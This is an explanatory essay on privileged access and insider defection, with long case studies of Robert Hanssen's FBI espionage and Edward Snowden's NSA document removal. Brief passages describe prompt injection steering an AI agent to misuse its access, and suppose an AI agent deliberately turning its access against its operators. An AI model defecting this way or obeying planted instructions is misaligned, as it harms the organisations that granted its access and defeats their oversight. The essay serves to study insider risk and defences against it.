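# Privileged access and the harm done when trusted insiders, human or AI, defect

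## What privileged access is and why it matters when an insider defects

Privileged access is access to a computer system beyond what an ordinary user has, such as the power to change the system, read other people's files or grant rights to others. Every organisation that runs computers has to give it to somebody, because nobody can install, repair, back up and secure machines from an ordinary account. The same access lets its holder do harm. Engineers have written about this problem since at least the 1970s, when many people began to share one computer. It has grown as organisations have given privileged access to software and, more recently, to AI agents (programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks by operating other software).

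Suppose a firm has a Windows network, and three of its employees each decide to hurt it: a clerk who pays suppliers, a system administrator, and a backup operator who makes nightly copies of its files.

A clerk who can open the payment program, the supplier list and her department's shared folder can invent a supplier and pay it, delete the folder, or sell the list to a competitor. This may cost the firm a lot of money, but her account can't open the payroll, the board's papers or other departments' files.

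The administrator has no such boundary. A Windows domain is the set of accounts and computers that a firm manages together, and a domain controller is a server that holds those accounts and checks their passwords. According to Microsoft, members of the Administrators group on a domain controller have unrestricted access to the whole domain. They can change who belongs to every administrative group, take ownership of any file, and manage the security log, which an investigator would want to read afterwards.

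Backing up a computer requires access to every file, so members of the Backup Operators group can copy and restore everything on it, whatever permissions protect the files. They cannot add themselves to the administrators' groups or change a server's settings. But they can replace files on domain controllers, including operating system files, so Microsoft counts them as administrators. Microsoft's *Back up files and directories* warns that someone with the right to back up files could take the backup to his own computer, restore it there and read whatever the firm had not encrypted. It advises giving the right only to trusted users, because nobody can be sure whether a user is backing up data or stealing it.

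### Insiders and their access

An *insider* is a person, program or AI agent that an organisation has given access to its systems or secrets. The word doesn't imply wrongdoing, although in some official usage it once did. Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defined an insider as a person who exploits legitimate access or intends to. It dropped that wording partly because it didn't separate the few people who would do harm from everyone who could. Its present definition covers any person who has, or used to have, authorised access. Including former access is sensible because an account can stay active after its owner leaves the job.

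American definitions of "insider" still differ. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives one that covers any person with authorised access, which leaves out software. It also gives an older one that covers an "entity" using its access in ways that the people who granted it did not approve. That wording can include software, but because it requires misuse, it doesn't help a firm decide beforehand how much access to give.

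*Defection* is an insider's deliberate use of its access against those who granted it, whatever the motive. A spy who sells secrets, an engineer who wipes servers after a quarrel and an employee who leaks documents out of conscience all defect. The term does not imply that any of them was right or wrong. For an AI agent, "deliberate" means that the system selects the harmful action as a means to some goal, whether or not it has feelings or a conscience.

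NIST's *privileged user* entry describes someone with privileged access as "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. Trust in this sense follows from the authorization, because once someone has the access, the organisation depends on their good behaviour, whether or not it has reason to expect it.

*Standing access* is access that remains whether or not a current task needs it. Most organisations seem to have far too much of it. Microsoft's *Implementing Least-Privilege Administrative Models* describes midsized firms with dozens of accounts in the most powerful groups, and large firms with hundreds or thousands. It recommends keeping the Enterprise Admins group, which has power over every domain, essentially empty on ordinary days. When a job requires that power, the firm adds someone to the group, preferably has a colleague watch the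 work, and removes the person when the job is done. Microsoft's guidance for cloud systems calls such temporary grants "just-in-time access". An administrator who holds the rights for two hours a month can abuse them only during those two hours, unless he leaves himself a way back in.

Removing him from the group is an example of *revocation*, which means taking access away, including by cancelling credentials (passwords, keys, login tokens) already issued. Revocation can be hard to time. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the 1975 paper that introduced much of the field's vocabulary, Saltzer and Schroeder consider an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may badly disrupt the work.

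*Granted access* is what the organisation has formally permitted the insider to do. *Reachable access* is everything the insider can actually do, including by using borrowed credentials, configuration errors or rights the insider can acquire. The backup operator has been granted access to make and restore copies, but he can reach almost the whole firm.

In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro make a similar distinction between permission, which is what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, and authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through others. If Alice may read a file and is willing to send Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read it but not the permission. They give the example of a solitaire game, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a score, but which ran with all the player's authority on the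 common operating systems of the time. It could have searched the player's email for something worth selling without breaking any of the system's rules. Miller and Shapiro count only what a program can do within those rules. Reachable access is broader because it also includes what an insider can do outside them, such as using a colleague's password found on a desk.

Working out what someone can access takes more than reading a list of permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this by asking whether someone named O'Hara can access file X. Answering that means checking whether his name is on the file's access list, whether he can change the list, whether he can change the rule on who may change the list, and so on upwards. Miller and Shapiro add that nobody can in general predict whether a program will gain a given permission. A cautious analysis can give either a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

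Windows administrator groups are a clear example of O'Hara's problem. The Administrators, Domain Admins and Enterprise Admins groups are granted different rights, but a member of any one can add himself to the other two, so members of all three can reach the same access. According to Microsoft's guidance on least privilege, firms often put more people in Administrators than in the other two groups because they believe it is less powerful.

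In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) mapped logins, group memberships and administrative rights across an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. An attacker who took over almost any machine could take over many others by using the rights of the people logged in to it. Nobody had planned this. People changed roles but kept their rights over the old servers, and large groups received access to a machine for a particular occasion and kept it afterwards. Each decision was reasonable locally, but nobody had the tools to see their combined effect.

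In the same study, Dunagan and colleagues also found that an administrator, using software that picked out the most useful changes, could in a few hours identify a set that would cut by 96% the number of machines from which an attacker could reach a large part of the organisation. The study is old, and they analysed only one organisation in detail because the data could guide an attack on it, but they expected many others to be similarly exposed.

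*Reachable harm* is the worst damage an insider could do with its reachable access. Most insiders never do nearly that much.

### Defection, error and stolen credentials

Insiders also cause harm without meaning to. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, counts malicious, complacent and unintentional acts as insider threats. Harm can also occur without the insider doing anything, when an outsider steals the insider's password and logs in as them.

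When someone tries to delete a database, the computer checks whether the account has the right to do so. The account has that right whether the person using it is an angry owner, a careless one or a thief, so all three can do the same harm. Microsoft's guidance on least privilege gives the example of an administrator who unwittingly opens an email attachment containing a virus. The harm depends on which account he is using. If he has logged in with the account that administers the whole domain, the virus gains control of every computer in it. If his account administers only his own machine, the virus controls only that machine. If he is using an ordinary account, the virus can reach his own files but cannot install further malicious software.

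Error, theft and defection differ in how much damage they are likely to do. Errors happen at random and usually miss the worst target. A thief who steals a login has the access but may not know where the valuable things are. A defector knows the systems, chooses the moment and can prepare for the investigation, and so will tend to come closest to doing the most damage the access allows. Organizations can address error with training and testing, theft with more secure logins, and defection with vetting and supervision. Limits on access help with all three.

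AI agents blur the categories somewhat. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page that an agent will read, and the agent may follow them. This resembles a stolen password more than a betrayal, because the outsider is using the agent's access for their own purpose.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper offers eight design principles for protecting information, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They treated a violation of a principle as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design, not as a breach of an absolute rule.

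*Least privilege* is the rule that each person or program has only the access its present task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than from betrayal. They add that having fewer privileged programs reduces the interactions among them, which makes unintended uses of privilege less likely, and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. The military version they cite, *need-to-know*, lets a person see a secret only if their current work requires it, however high their clearance.

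Miller and Shapiro point out that it is unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and they call the difference enormous. A firm could cut every list of permissions to the minimum and still employ a backup operator who can read everything.

Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, everyone starts with no access and each grant requires a reason. This makes the firm's mistakes easier to catch, because employees soon complain if they lack access they need, while access that the firm forgot to refuse can go unnoticed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

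*Separation of duties* means dividing a dangerous power so that no single holder can use it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder call their version separation of privilege and credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with seeing its relevance to computers in 1973. They explain it through a lock that needs two keys. Once different people or programs hold the keys, no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose what the lock protects, so the principle explicitly covers defection. The *two-person rule* applies the same idea by requiring a second person to approve an action or be present for it. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

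A lock that needs two keys fails if both keyholders collude. Controls on administrators have another weakness, because administrators can often remove them. Microsoft acknowledges that a domain's main Administrator account can ultimately reverse the restrictions Microsoft recommends for it, which are meant to slow an attacker down and limit the damage. To restrict an administrator reliably, a firm has to put the controls where the administrator cannot change them.

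### The chance of defection and the damage it does

NPSA defines insider risk as the likelihood of harm from an insider together with its impact. Vetting (background checks, references, interviews, and attention to how people behave once hired) lowers the chance that an insider defects, and limits on access lower the damage if one does. That claim needs to be tested against the record of actual defections, and a later section turns it into a formula.

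A two-person rule probably deters some defectors as well as containing them, since recruiting an accomplice is risky. But limits on access can also stop someone from repairing a system during a breakdown, which is why, as Dunagan and colleagues acknowledge, it may be important for a powerful account to keep rights that it seldom uses. If vetting worked well enough, a firm could reasonably decide to limit access less.

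It is hard to argue that vetting works well enough for present AI systems. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) starts from the older practice of basing a system's security on a small set of predictable parts. But a language model can produce different outputs for the same request, so training it never to do something gives only a statistical assurance, which depends on the inputs and the surroundings. An attacker can still succeed against a model that refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, and nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy. One response, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe as increasingly prominent, is to treat the model as untrusted and enforce limits through separate software that checks what it tries to do.

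They are mainly concerned with outsiders who manipulate a model, and a model that turned on its operators unprompted would be a different failure. The argument still applies, because the missing proof concerns the model's behaviour, whatever triggers it. Vetting people does not provide proof either, but employers have long experience of how people with a given history tend to behave, and much less experience of a model released a few months ago. An organisation that cannot tell how far it has lowered the chance of defection has more reason to limit the damage.

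Doing so is harder for an agent than for a clerk, because the access an agent needs changes with each request. It is harder still for an *AI defender*, an AI system used to protect computers, networks or other AI systems from attack. To notice an intruder, the defender may have to read what everyone on the network is doing, which puts it in a position much like the backup operator's. To stop an intruder, it may have to cancel accounts and shut down machines, much like the administrator.

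## Robert Hanssen: espionage with ordinary reading rights

Robert Hanssen, an agent of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), sold secrets to Soviet and then Russian intelligence on and off from November 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. For most of his career he worked in counterintelligence, which involves finding foreign spies and recruiting sources inside foreign intelligence services. He did almost all of his damage by reading files and passing on their contents.

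*A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) is the official report of the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, chaired by former FBI director William Webster. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) is a short public version of a 674-page secret report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. Both inquiries interviewed Hanssen, who had agreed to cooperate in return for a plea deal. Some of what they report about his methods, and nearly all of what they report about his motives, therefore depends on his own account, which is hard to trust because he had lied to his colleagues for twenty years.

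### Three periods of spying and the jobs behind them

Hanssen joined the FBI's New York office in the late 1970s and worked on a squad that handled ordinary crime. The office did not restrict or monitor access to its closed file room, and according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General he spent hours there reading files on Soviet espionage. He did not need the files for his work, but they let him identify some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources. Within six months he had arranged a move to Soviet counterintelligence, where he ran the office's counterintelligence database. In November 1979 he offered his services to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, which paid him at least $21,000 over the next year and a half.

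The most valuable secret Hanssen gave the GRU was the identity of one of its own officers, a long-standing American source known as Top Hat. Hanssen told the Webster commission that he exposed the officer because he feared the man might be a threat to him. Presumably a source inside the GRU could have heard that the GRU was buying secrets from someone at the FBI. Hanssen's first period of spying ended in the spring of 1981, when his wife found him in the basement reading a message from the GRU.

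He did not spy for the next four years, but he held two headquarters jobs that gave him far more information to sell, without requiring him to run an operation. The Budget Unit prepared the FBI's funding requests to Congress, so he saw sensitive material from every part of the Intelligence Division and worked with the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) on joint projects. In 1983 he joined the Soviet Analytical Unit, where he could read about the FBI's most sensitive human sources and technical operations against the Soviet Union.

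In October 1985, days after taking charge of a surveillance squad in New York, Hanssen wrote to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, offering a box of documents for $100,000. Much of what he gave the KGB came from the Analytical Unit, which he had already left. Revoking access does little in such a case, because it can't take back what a person has already read.

The FBI sent him back to the same unit in 1987 as a supervisor. He later told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he found the post "overwhelmingly attractive" because it let him see so much. During this second period he passed thousands of pages to the KGB, including American plans for nuclear war and the identities of past and current sources. He once left headquarters with a Top Secret volume about a programme for responding to a nuclear attack, photographed it in the back of his car and returned it. In 1990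 he joined the staff who inspect the FBI's field offices, and he also sold documents he picked up during inspections. He broke off contact in December 1991.

By 1994 Hanssen had failed as a manager, and the following year the FBI moved him to an out-of-the-way job as its liaison at the State Department's Office of Foreign Missions. The work took a few hours a day, nobody supervised him, and in six years nobody wrote him a performance review. But the FBI gave him a desktop computer connected to Automated Case Support (ACS), the system that held the records of all its investigations. He had lost his staff and his prospects, but he could still read thousands of classified documents. Most of what he sold the Russians in his third period of spying, from 1999 to 2001, came from ACS.

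### How much of the damage was Hanssen's

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General calls Hanssen the most damaging spy in FBI history. He betrayed dozens of human sources, and the Soviet authorities executed at least three of them. His second period of spying alone did hundreds of millions of dollars of damage to American intelligence programmes, though the public summary doesn't break that figure down. The Webster commission estimates that over his career he handed over 26 diskettes and 6,000 pages in more than forty deliveries, for about $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

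Hanssen's responsibility for the deaths is harder to establish. Two of the executed men were Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, KGB officers who were the FBI's most significant Soviet sources at the time. Hanssen named them in October 1985, but Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was also spying for the KGB, had already named both in June. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General therefore says that Hanssen confirmed what Ames had said and contributed to the executions. The public evidence doesn't show whether the KGB was ready to act on Ames's word alone or wanted a second source before arresting two of its own officers.

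Top Hat's fate is a reason not to blame Hanssen too much. Hanssen had exposed him by 1981, and Ames exposed him again some years later. The Soviets did not arrest him until 1986, at least five years after Hanssen first exposed him, and later executed him.

The Webster commission also attributes executions or imprisonments to what Hanssen took from ACS. This is hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's later account, which dates the executions to the second period, before ACS existed. The commission may have meant imprisonments, or it may have relied on an early damage assessment that investigators later revised.

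Other losses are easier to trace to Hanssen. He told the KGB that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, an American diplomat, for espionage. Bloch's handlers warned him, and he avoided prosecution. In 1988 FBI analysts finished a study of more than fifty operations that had gone wrong since 1986. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General later concluded that Hanssen had compromised most of the significant ones.

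Ames also betrayed Motorin and Martynov, so Hanssen's share of the actual harm is smaller. His reachable harm is the same, because his job gave him their names regardless of what Ames did.

### What ordinary rights on ACS allowed

The Webster commission found that Hanssen had used only his ordinary rights in ACS. He was good with computers and had built databases for the FBI, but he didn't appear to have had administrator access or to have hacked into any files on the system. *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser, Assistant Director, Security*, given on the FBI's behalf in 2002, also said that Hanssen's "legitimate" permissions were enough.

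Agents could restrict a case in ACS to the people working on it or to the field office where it began, and the system applied one of these limits automatically to certain kinds of case. The commission thought the restrictions worked fairly well when people used them properly. For some of the most sensitive cases, the system hid the case's existence from users without the right access and notified the agent in charge if one of them tried to look.

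Many employees didn't know about the restrictions. One specialist who supported agents at an FBI engineering centre estimated that half of those agents had never heard of the restrictions until she told them. Investigators later found that Hanssen had opened thousands of files. About 500 of them should have had tighter limits, but much of what he read was generally available to ACS users. As a headquarters supervisor, he could also read cases that the system normally limited to a single field office.

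Hanssen also learned a good deal about restricted files without breaking into them. Agents who uploaded a restricted document often added a short description that anyone could read, and he found these descriptions "very revealing". A document in a restricted case file might also be in an unrestricted administrative file. ACS ignored searches for certain words, such as "Secret", so he used his knowledge of the FBI's programmes and people to choose other search terms.

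A presidential order bound staff with security clearances to the need-to-know rule, so Hanssen's granted access at the State Department was quite narrow on paper. His reachable access, however, covered a large part of the FBI's intelligence work. He told the commission, "Any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system." He had an interest in blaming his employer, but the commission's findings mostly support his claim. The FBI gave ordinary ACS users so much access that his rights were hardly privileged by its standards. Reducing the number of administrators, as the NSA attempted after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, would not have stopped him.

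Hanssen exceeded his access rights at least once outside ACS. In 1992 he got into the hard drives of colleagues and supervisors, grew nervous, and reported it himself, claiming he had been demonstrating a security flaw. Nobody questioned this. Later, FBI technicians found password-breaking software on his computer at the State Department. He said he had needed an administrator's password to install a colour printer, and the FBI took no action against him. These episodes suggest that he could probably have gained wider access if he had wanted it, but he seems not to have needed it.

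### Access to the investigation of himself

A spy who works in counterintelligence may be able to read about the search for spies. Hanssen could for most of his career, and he used what he learned to protect himself and to earn money.

Hanssen's 1985 letter to the KGB named Motorin, Martynov and a third man, Boris Yuzhin, as risks to his own security. All three were or had been in a position to tell the Americans about a source inside the FBI. He also gave the KGB a comprehensive FBI review of possible Soviet spies within the FBI. The review carried a request on its cover sheet for strict limits on who could read it. When he stopped spying in December 1991, he knew that the FBI and CIA were starting a new hunt for a mole (a spy working inside an agency). He said he stopped out of guilt, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General was sceptical, pointing to the mole hunt and the collapse of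 the Soviet Union.

In 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage and identified himself as an FBI agent who had once worked for the KGB. The officer turned him away, and the Russian government complained to Washington. The FBI opened an investigation to identify the man, and Hanssen followed its progress on the FBI's computers.

ACS made this sort of checking easy. According to the Webster commission, Hanssen searched for his own name in several spellings, his home address, the code names of espionage investigations and the names of agents who worked on them. He also looked for references to "dead drops", the hiding places where he and the Russians left packages for each other, and for signs that the FBI had assigned people to watch the ones he used.

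In the spring of 1999 Hanssen found the FBI's main Russian espionage case, the search for a mole who turned out to be Hanssen himself. The investigators believed they were looking for a CIA officer. The FBI had meant to keep the case off ACS because many people distrusted the system's security, but employees had uploaded many of the documents anyway, through poor training and simple mistakes. Hanssen had the suspect's name within a day. According to the commission, he later worked out that the FBI had dropped the case, because agents had removed their surveillance devices from the suspect's home and nobody was adding to the file. He realised that the investigators might now turn to someone else, perhaps to him.

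Access to the mole hunt helped Hanssen hide, and it also seems to have led him to start spying again. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General attributes his return in 1999 to his debts and his discovery of the investigation. He said that he wanted to warn the KGB and so "save" the innocent CIA officer, and that the case offered the excitement he craved.

Hanssen's searches of ACS, the FBI's case system, were probably not the main reason he lasted so long. The FBI was reluctant to suspect its own people, and in its search for this mole it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee until late 2000. Hanssen benefited from that mistake but doesn't seem to have caused it. His searches also didn't protect him at the end. In late 2000 the FBI received information that identified him, and it offered him a senior post at headquarters so that it could watch him there. The Webster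 commission saw no sign that he had learned of this investigation from ACS, although he later claimed to have suspected a tracking device in his car. On 18 February 2001 he left another package for the Russians, and the FBI arrested him.

### Logs that nobody read

Hanssen's searches for himself would have been very difficult to explain. ACS logged them, and Justice Department rules required the system to have an audit function, but the FBI normally reviewed the logs only after someone had made an allegation. After the arrest, FBI staff used the logs to reconstruct what he had opened. They also found more than twenty searches for the names of President Clinton's family and at least one for the FBI's director.

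An earlier review of these logs might have identified Hanssen, since innocent employees have little reason to search repeatedly for their own address and for the places where a spy leaves packages. Knowing that somebody was checking might also have deterred him. Hanssen told the Webster commission that he probably would not have made those searches if the FBI had been monitoring computer use. He would then have stolen fewer files, but also left less evidence against himself.

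Hanssen's claims about deterrence deserve some caution. He told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Yet he deposited KGB cash in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters, and his approach in the garage could easily have exposed him. Either he thought the risk was tiny or he did not always care about it. When the DOJ Office of the Inspector General asked what would have deterred him most, he chose a serious system of financial disclosure, which would have made him account for the money.

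Audits of ACS could not have caught Hanssen in the 1980s, because the system did not exist until 1995 and he was often copying paper. In late 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested Motorin and Martynov, and it set up a six-person task force to find out how it had lost them. Such a search usually starts with a list of everyone who knew about the source, but the task force could not make one because the FBI had kept poor track of its documents and too many employees had ignored the need-to-know rule. The FBI therefore investigated none of the employees who knew about the two cases. In September 1987 the task force reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, but it had not explained the losses.

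The CIA was in a somewhat better position than the FBI. A joint FBI and CIA team reported in 1993 that 40 CIA employees, including Ames, had had access to the operations lost in 1985 and 1986. The team produced no comparable list for the FBI. The CIA list was only a start, and the team failed to single out Ames in its report despite strong evidence against him. But an investigator can work through 40 names. Limits on access reduce what an insider can steal and shorten the list of suspects when something goes missing.

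### Looser restrictions after September 2001

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 came less than seven months after Hanssen's arrest, and the FBI responded by making ACS more open. Agents pursuing leads on the attacks had run into restricted files that might have been relevant. On 3 October senior officials ordered that any optional restriction on a case would need an assistant director's approval. A week later they announced that the FBI would remove many of the automatic restrictions that same evening. The Webster commission's figures imply that the kinds of case limited to a single office fell from 22 to 6, and the kinds limited to people working on the case from 11 to 8. International terrorism investigations were among those that lost their protection.

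Agents had less than a day to review their cases and ask for exceptions, and senior management made the decision essentially without consulting the FBI's security staff. The decision gave people across the FBI access to intelligence wiretap material, which the law allows criminal investigators to use only under tight conditions. This material would be hard to restrict again, because ACS had no separate category for such cases and agents might already have used what they had read.

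The commission accepted that the decision might be defensible and objected mainly to how the FBI had made it, which seems fair. An agent trying to prevent another attack may not know in advance which old file matters, and a strict need-to-know rule works only if somebody does. The FBI had already had trouble when a case needed attention and nobody with access was available.

The FBI's New York office provides some evidence on the other side. When the office tested ACS in 1995, it had an intern from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology look for weaknesses using an ordinary account. The intern got into several restricted files in an afternoon. Afterwards, New York's agents generally refused to upload certain kinds of national security information, against FBI policy. The Webster commission found that Hanssen's spying had endangered only two of New York's human sources, through documents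 that other offices had uploaded. The Washington office, which had uploaded more, lost many sources.

This comparison is rough because the commission doesn't give the number of sources each office had, and Hanssen may have had other reasons to know more about Washington's. New York's caution also meant that agents elsewhere could not find its information. Counterespionage units that distrusted ACS built their own databases, which the FBI's security staff did not supervise.

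### What the FBI changed, and what it had not changed by 2007

The FBI had begun to reform before the inquiries finished. It created a separate security division, and Senser listed stronger computer audits among its first measures. In 2003 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General made 21 recommendations, including immediate alerts when somebody tried to open a sensitive case without authority, audits to catch employees checking whether they were under investigation, and closer scrutiny of people with unusually broad access. The office also asked for a permanent unit whose only job would be to look for spies inside the FBI.

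Four years later, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found significant progress on most of these. About 10,000 employees had to file financial disclosures in 2006, and the FBI hoped to cover all 19,000 who had access to a particularly sensitive class of intelligence by 2008. The number of people subject to periodic or random polygraph tests had risen from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005. A written policy now barred employees from taking part in, or learning about, an investigation in which they might be suspects. The policy also helped because some supervisors in the Hanssen and Ames cases had been unwilling to influence the investigation, thinking they might be suspects. The FBI had set up the unit to look for internal spies in 2002 but also gave it other work, and agreed to let it concentrate on finding spies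 only after several years of disagreement.

ACS had improved less. In 2003 the FBI had argued that technical changes to ACS would not be "a smart business decision", because a replacement called Virtual Case File was due that December. The FBI abandoned Virtual Case File in January 2005, and expected to finish the next replacement, Sentinel, in December 2009. It had added monitoring to ACS and kept the details classified, but the system still had technical weaknesses. The FBI had also dissolved the 20-person unit that taught employees to use ACS and its other systems, and by 2007 it had one official ACS instructor. It still had not dealt with the risk of employees walking out of the building with documents, as Hanssen had often done. Yen (2007), reporting for the Associated Press, quoted an FBI official who said that the bureau fully intended to carry out the remaining measures but gave no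 date.

By then the FBI had already had a similar case. Leandro Aragoncillo joined the bureau in July 2004 as an intelligence analyst in New Jersey. He had passed a polygraph that included a question about disclosing classified information, although he also took documents from his earlier job in the Vice President's office. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, he searched ACS every day for material his work did not require, and the FBI did not notice. Over three and a half months he downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines, 37 of them classified Secret, and sent them to current and former Philippine officials.

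In November 2004 a colleague saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on Aragoncillo's screen and reported it the same day. The security officer doubted that anyone would misuse ACS on a screen that faced the room, and he never considered checking the log. In March 2005 the FBI's security division heard about Aragoncillo's involvement in an associate's immigration case and passed it on as possible ordinary misconduct. The FBI finally audited his ACS searches in July 2005, eight months after the colleague's report, and opened an espionage investigation almost at once.

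## Edward Snowden and the NSA's attempt to cut administrator access

Edward Snowden worked as a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American government networks. In 2012 and 2013 he secretly copied a large number of classified documents, and in June 2013 journalists began publishing some of them. The first article revealed a court order that made the telephone company Verizon hand over records of its customers' calls. Snowden was a system administrator for most of the time he was copying, whereas Hanssen had needed only ordinary reading rights. After Snowden left, the NSA tried to reduce the number of people with administrator access.

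The fullest public account of Snowden's methods is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), released with many passages blacked out. Committee staff did not interview Snowden because they did not want to interfere with a possible trial. They also did not interview his colleagues or managers. They spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews conducted by others, and relied heavily on the NSA's reconstruction. The committee's account of his access is therefore mostly the NSA's version.

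### An administrator who moved files for a living

Snowden worked for the CIA from 2006 and moved to the NSA in 2009, as an employee of a contractor that Dell bought the same year. His CIA managers had repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour, but the NSA didn't know this when it approved him. It had checked a shared database of security clearances a few weeks before an entry about him appeared there. That entry apparently later led the CIA to refuse him access to its information. The details of the entry remain classified, and the committee could not tell whether the NSA would have acted on it. Investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors. They also found no character references beyond the two people he had named, his mother and his girlfriend.

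At the end of March 2012 Snowden moved to Hawaii to work as an administrator in the technical support office of an NSA centre. Part of his job was to move large numbers of files between internal servers for other employees. A man who later supervised him at another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, described in The Cipher Brief the access that came with such a post. It potentially covered at least some of the agency's workstations, servers and network devices, as well as shared drives and the inner workings of some databases. It did not include raw signals intelligence (the intercepted communications themselves).

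According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden began copying material in bulk on 12 July 2012. He used common downloading tools that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators, and nothing he did required advanced skills. The tools collected whatever they could reach on the internal web pages of the NSA and other intelligence agencies, whether or not it concerned surveillance or privacy.

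The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not set them off because his job involved transferring large amounts of data. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal storage was much fuller than most people's and asked him why, and Snowden gave an answer that fitted his duties. The colleague could not easily tell theft from work, the same difficulty Microsoft describes with backup operators.

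Until then, Snowden had mostly used access rights the NSA had given him, but for a purpose it had not approved. The committee notes that he was authorised to move large quantities of data around the network but not to take any of it out. He then went beyond what his job required, using his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal drives and copy what interested him. He also searched the drives of people deciding whether to hire him for another post, looking for files about the decision.

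According to the committee, he also asked several colleagues for their login credentials so that he could get information that they could access and he could not. One colleague later lost a security clearance and resigned. In an online question session in January 2014, Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues. The public evidence does not show exactly what he told them or how much he accessed through their accounts.

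To take the documents out of the building, Snowden needed a way around the NSA's monitoring. In late August 2012 he asked for a type of workstation that required no special approval. These workstations were common at the Hawaii centre, partly because the NSA had recently bought many desktop computers and wanted to use them. The setup left a gap that he knew how to exploit, and the committee found no evidence that the NSA was aware of the gap.

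The Department of Defense Inspector General, who audited the NSA's security reforms in 2016, dates Snowden's removal of documents from August 2012 to May 2013. This may not contradict the committee's July date, since he could have spent some weeks copying files within the network before he began to take them out. The committee uses the July date in its argument about his motives, stressing that he started within weeks of an email quarrel in which a manager rebuked him for copying in a senior executive. Snowden has said that his "breaking point" was the March 2013 congressional testimony of James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence. Both the July and August dates are well before that testimony, though he may have decided to publish the documents some time after he began collecting them.

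### A new post in a cyber-defence centre

In late March 2013 Snowden left Dell for Booz Allen Hamilton and a job at the NSA's National Threat Operations Center. The centre helped defend American military networks against foreign hackers, and he was to analyse the hackers and the networks they used. The committee says the post gave him access to more documents, many of which he later removed.

Snowden's supervisor wrote in The Cipher Brief that analysts do not normally have administrator rights, because someone with both kinds of access would hold "the keys to the kingdom". This separation of duties works only if the agency cancels people's old rights when they change jobs. Snowden left one directorate on a Friday and started in another the following Monday. His supervisor thought it quite possible that he had kept some of his administrator privileges, but this was speculation, and the House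 Intelligence Committee does not settle the question.

The committee does describe a simpler failure to revoke access. Snowden's new desk lacked the kind of workstation he had been exploiting, so he went back after hours to his old desk, in a building twenty minutes' drive away, and took documents from there. He had no work reason to visit the old building, but he could still get in and use the machine.

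Some of the NSA's other limits held. Snowden twice asked his supervisor how to get access to data from PRISM, a programme that collects communications from American internet companies, but he never got it. Two auditors checked his searches in the main signals intelligence system. But the presentations, training materials, drafts and finished reports that he took were available elsewhere on the network, and his supervisor says the auditors would not have seen him taking them. He does not appear to have taken raw intelligence. The NSA guarded the data that PRISM collected much more closely than the slides explaining how PRISM worked, and the slides made the programme public.

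On 15 May 2013 Snowden asked for two weeks' unpaid medical leave, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. His employer started looking for him on 3 June and reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the first article appeared. He had been copying documents for about ten months.

The committee thinks that a few fairly simple changes would have greatly reduced what he took, or stopped him. The NSA could have detected misuse of the downloading tools, disabled removable storage on the computers of people who did not need it for work, and required a second person for transfers to removable storage. The last looks the most useful to me in principle, because it does not depend on software detecting that an administrator's copying is unusual.

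Requiring a colleague's approval might not have stopped Snowden, however. If several colleagues did lend him their credentials, one of them might also have approved a transfer just because he asked.

### The disputed damage

The committee says Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from two classified networks, the NSA's own and one shared by all the intelligence agencies. That figure leaves out another 374,000 documents that were blank, which suggests he did not look closely at what he was copying. By August 2016, journalists had published or cited fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million.

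Snowden disputes the number. He wrote on Twitter that it seemed to come from Heartbeat, a system he had built with authorisation from two levels of management. Techdirt's *House Intel Committee Says Snowden's Not A Whistleblower* argues that he touched 1.5 million documents because his job was to move them, and that he took far fewer. His lawyer, Ben Wizner, called the figure "nonsensical" in The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016).

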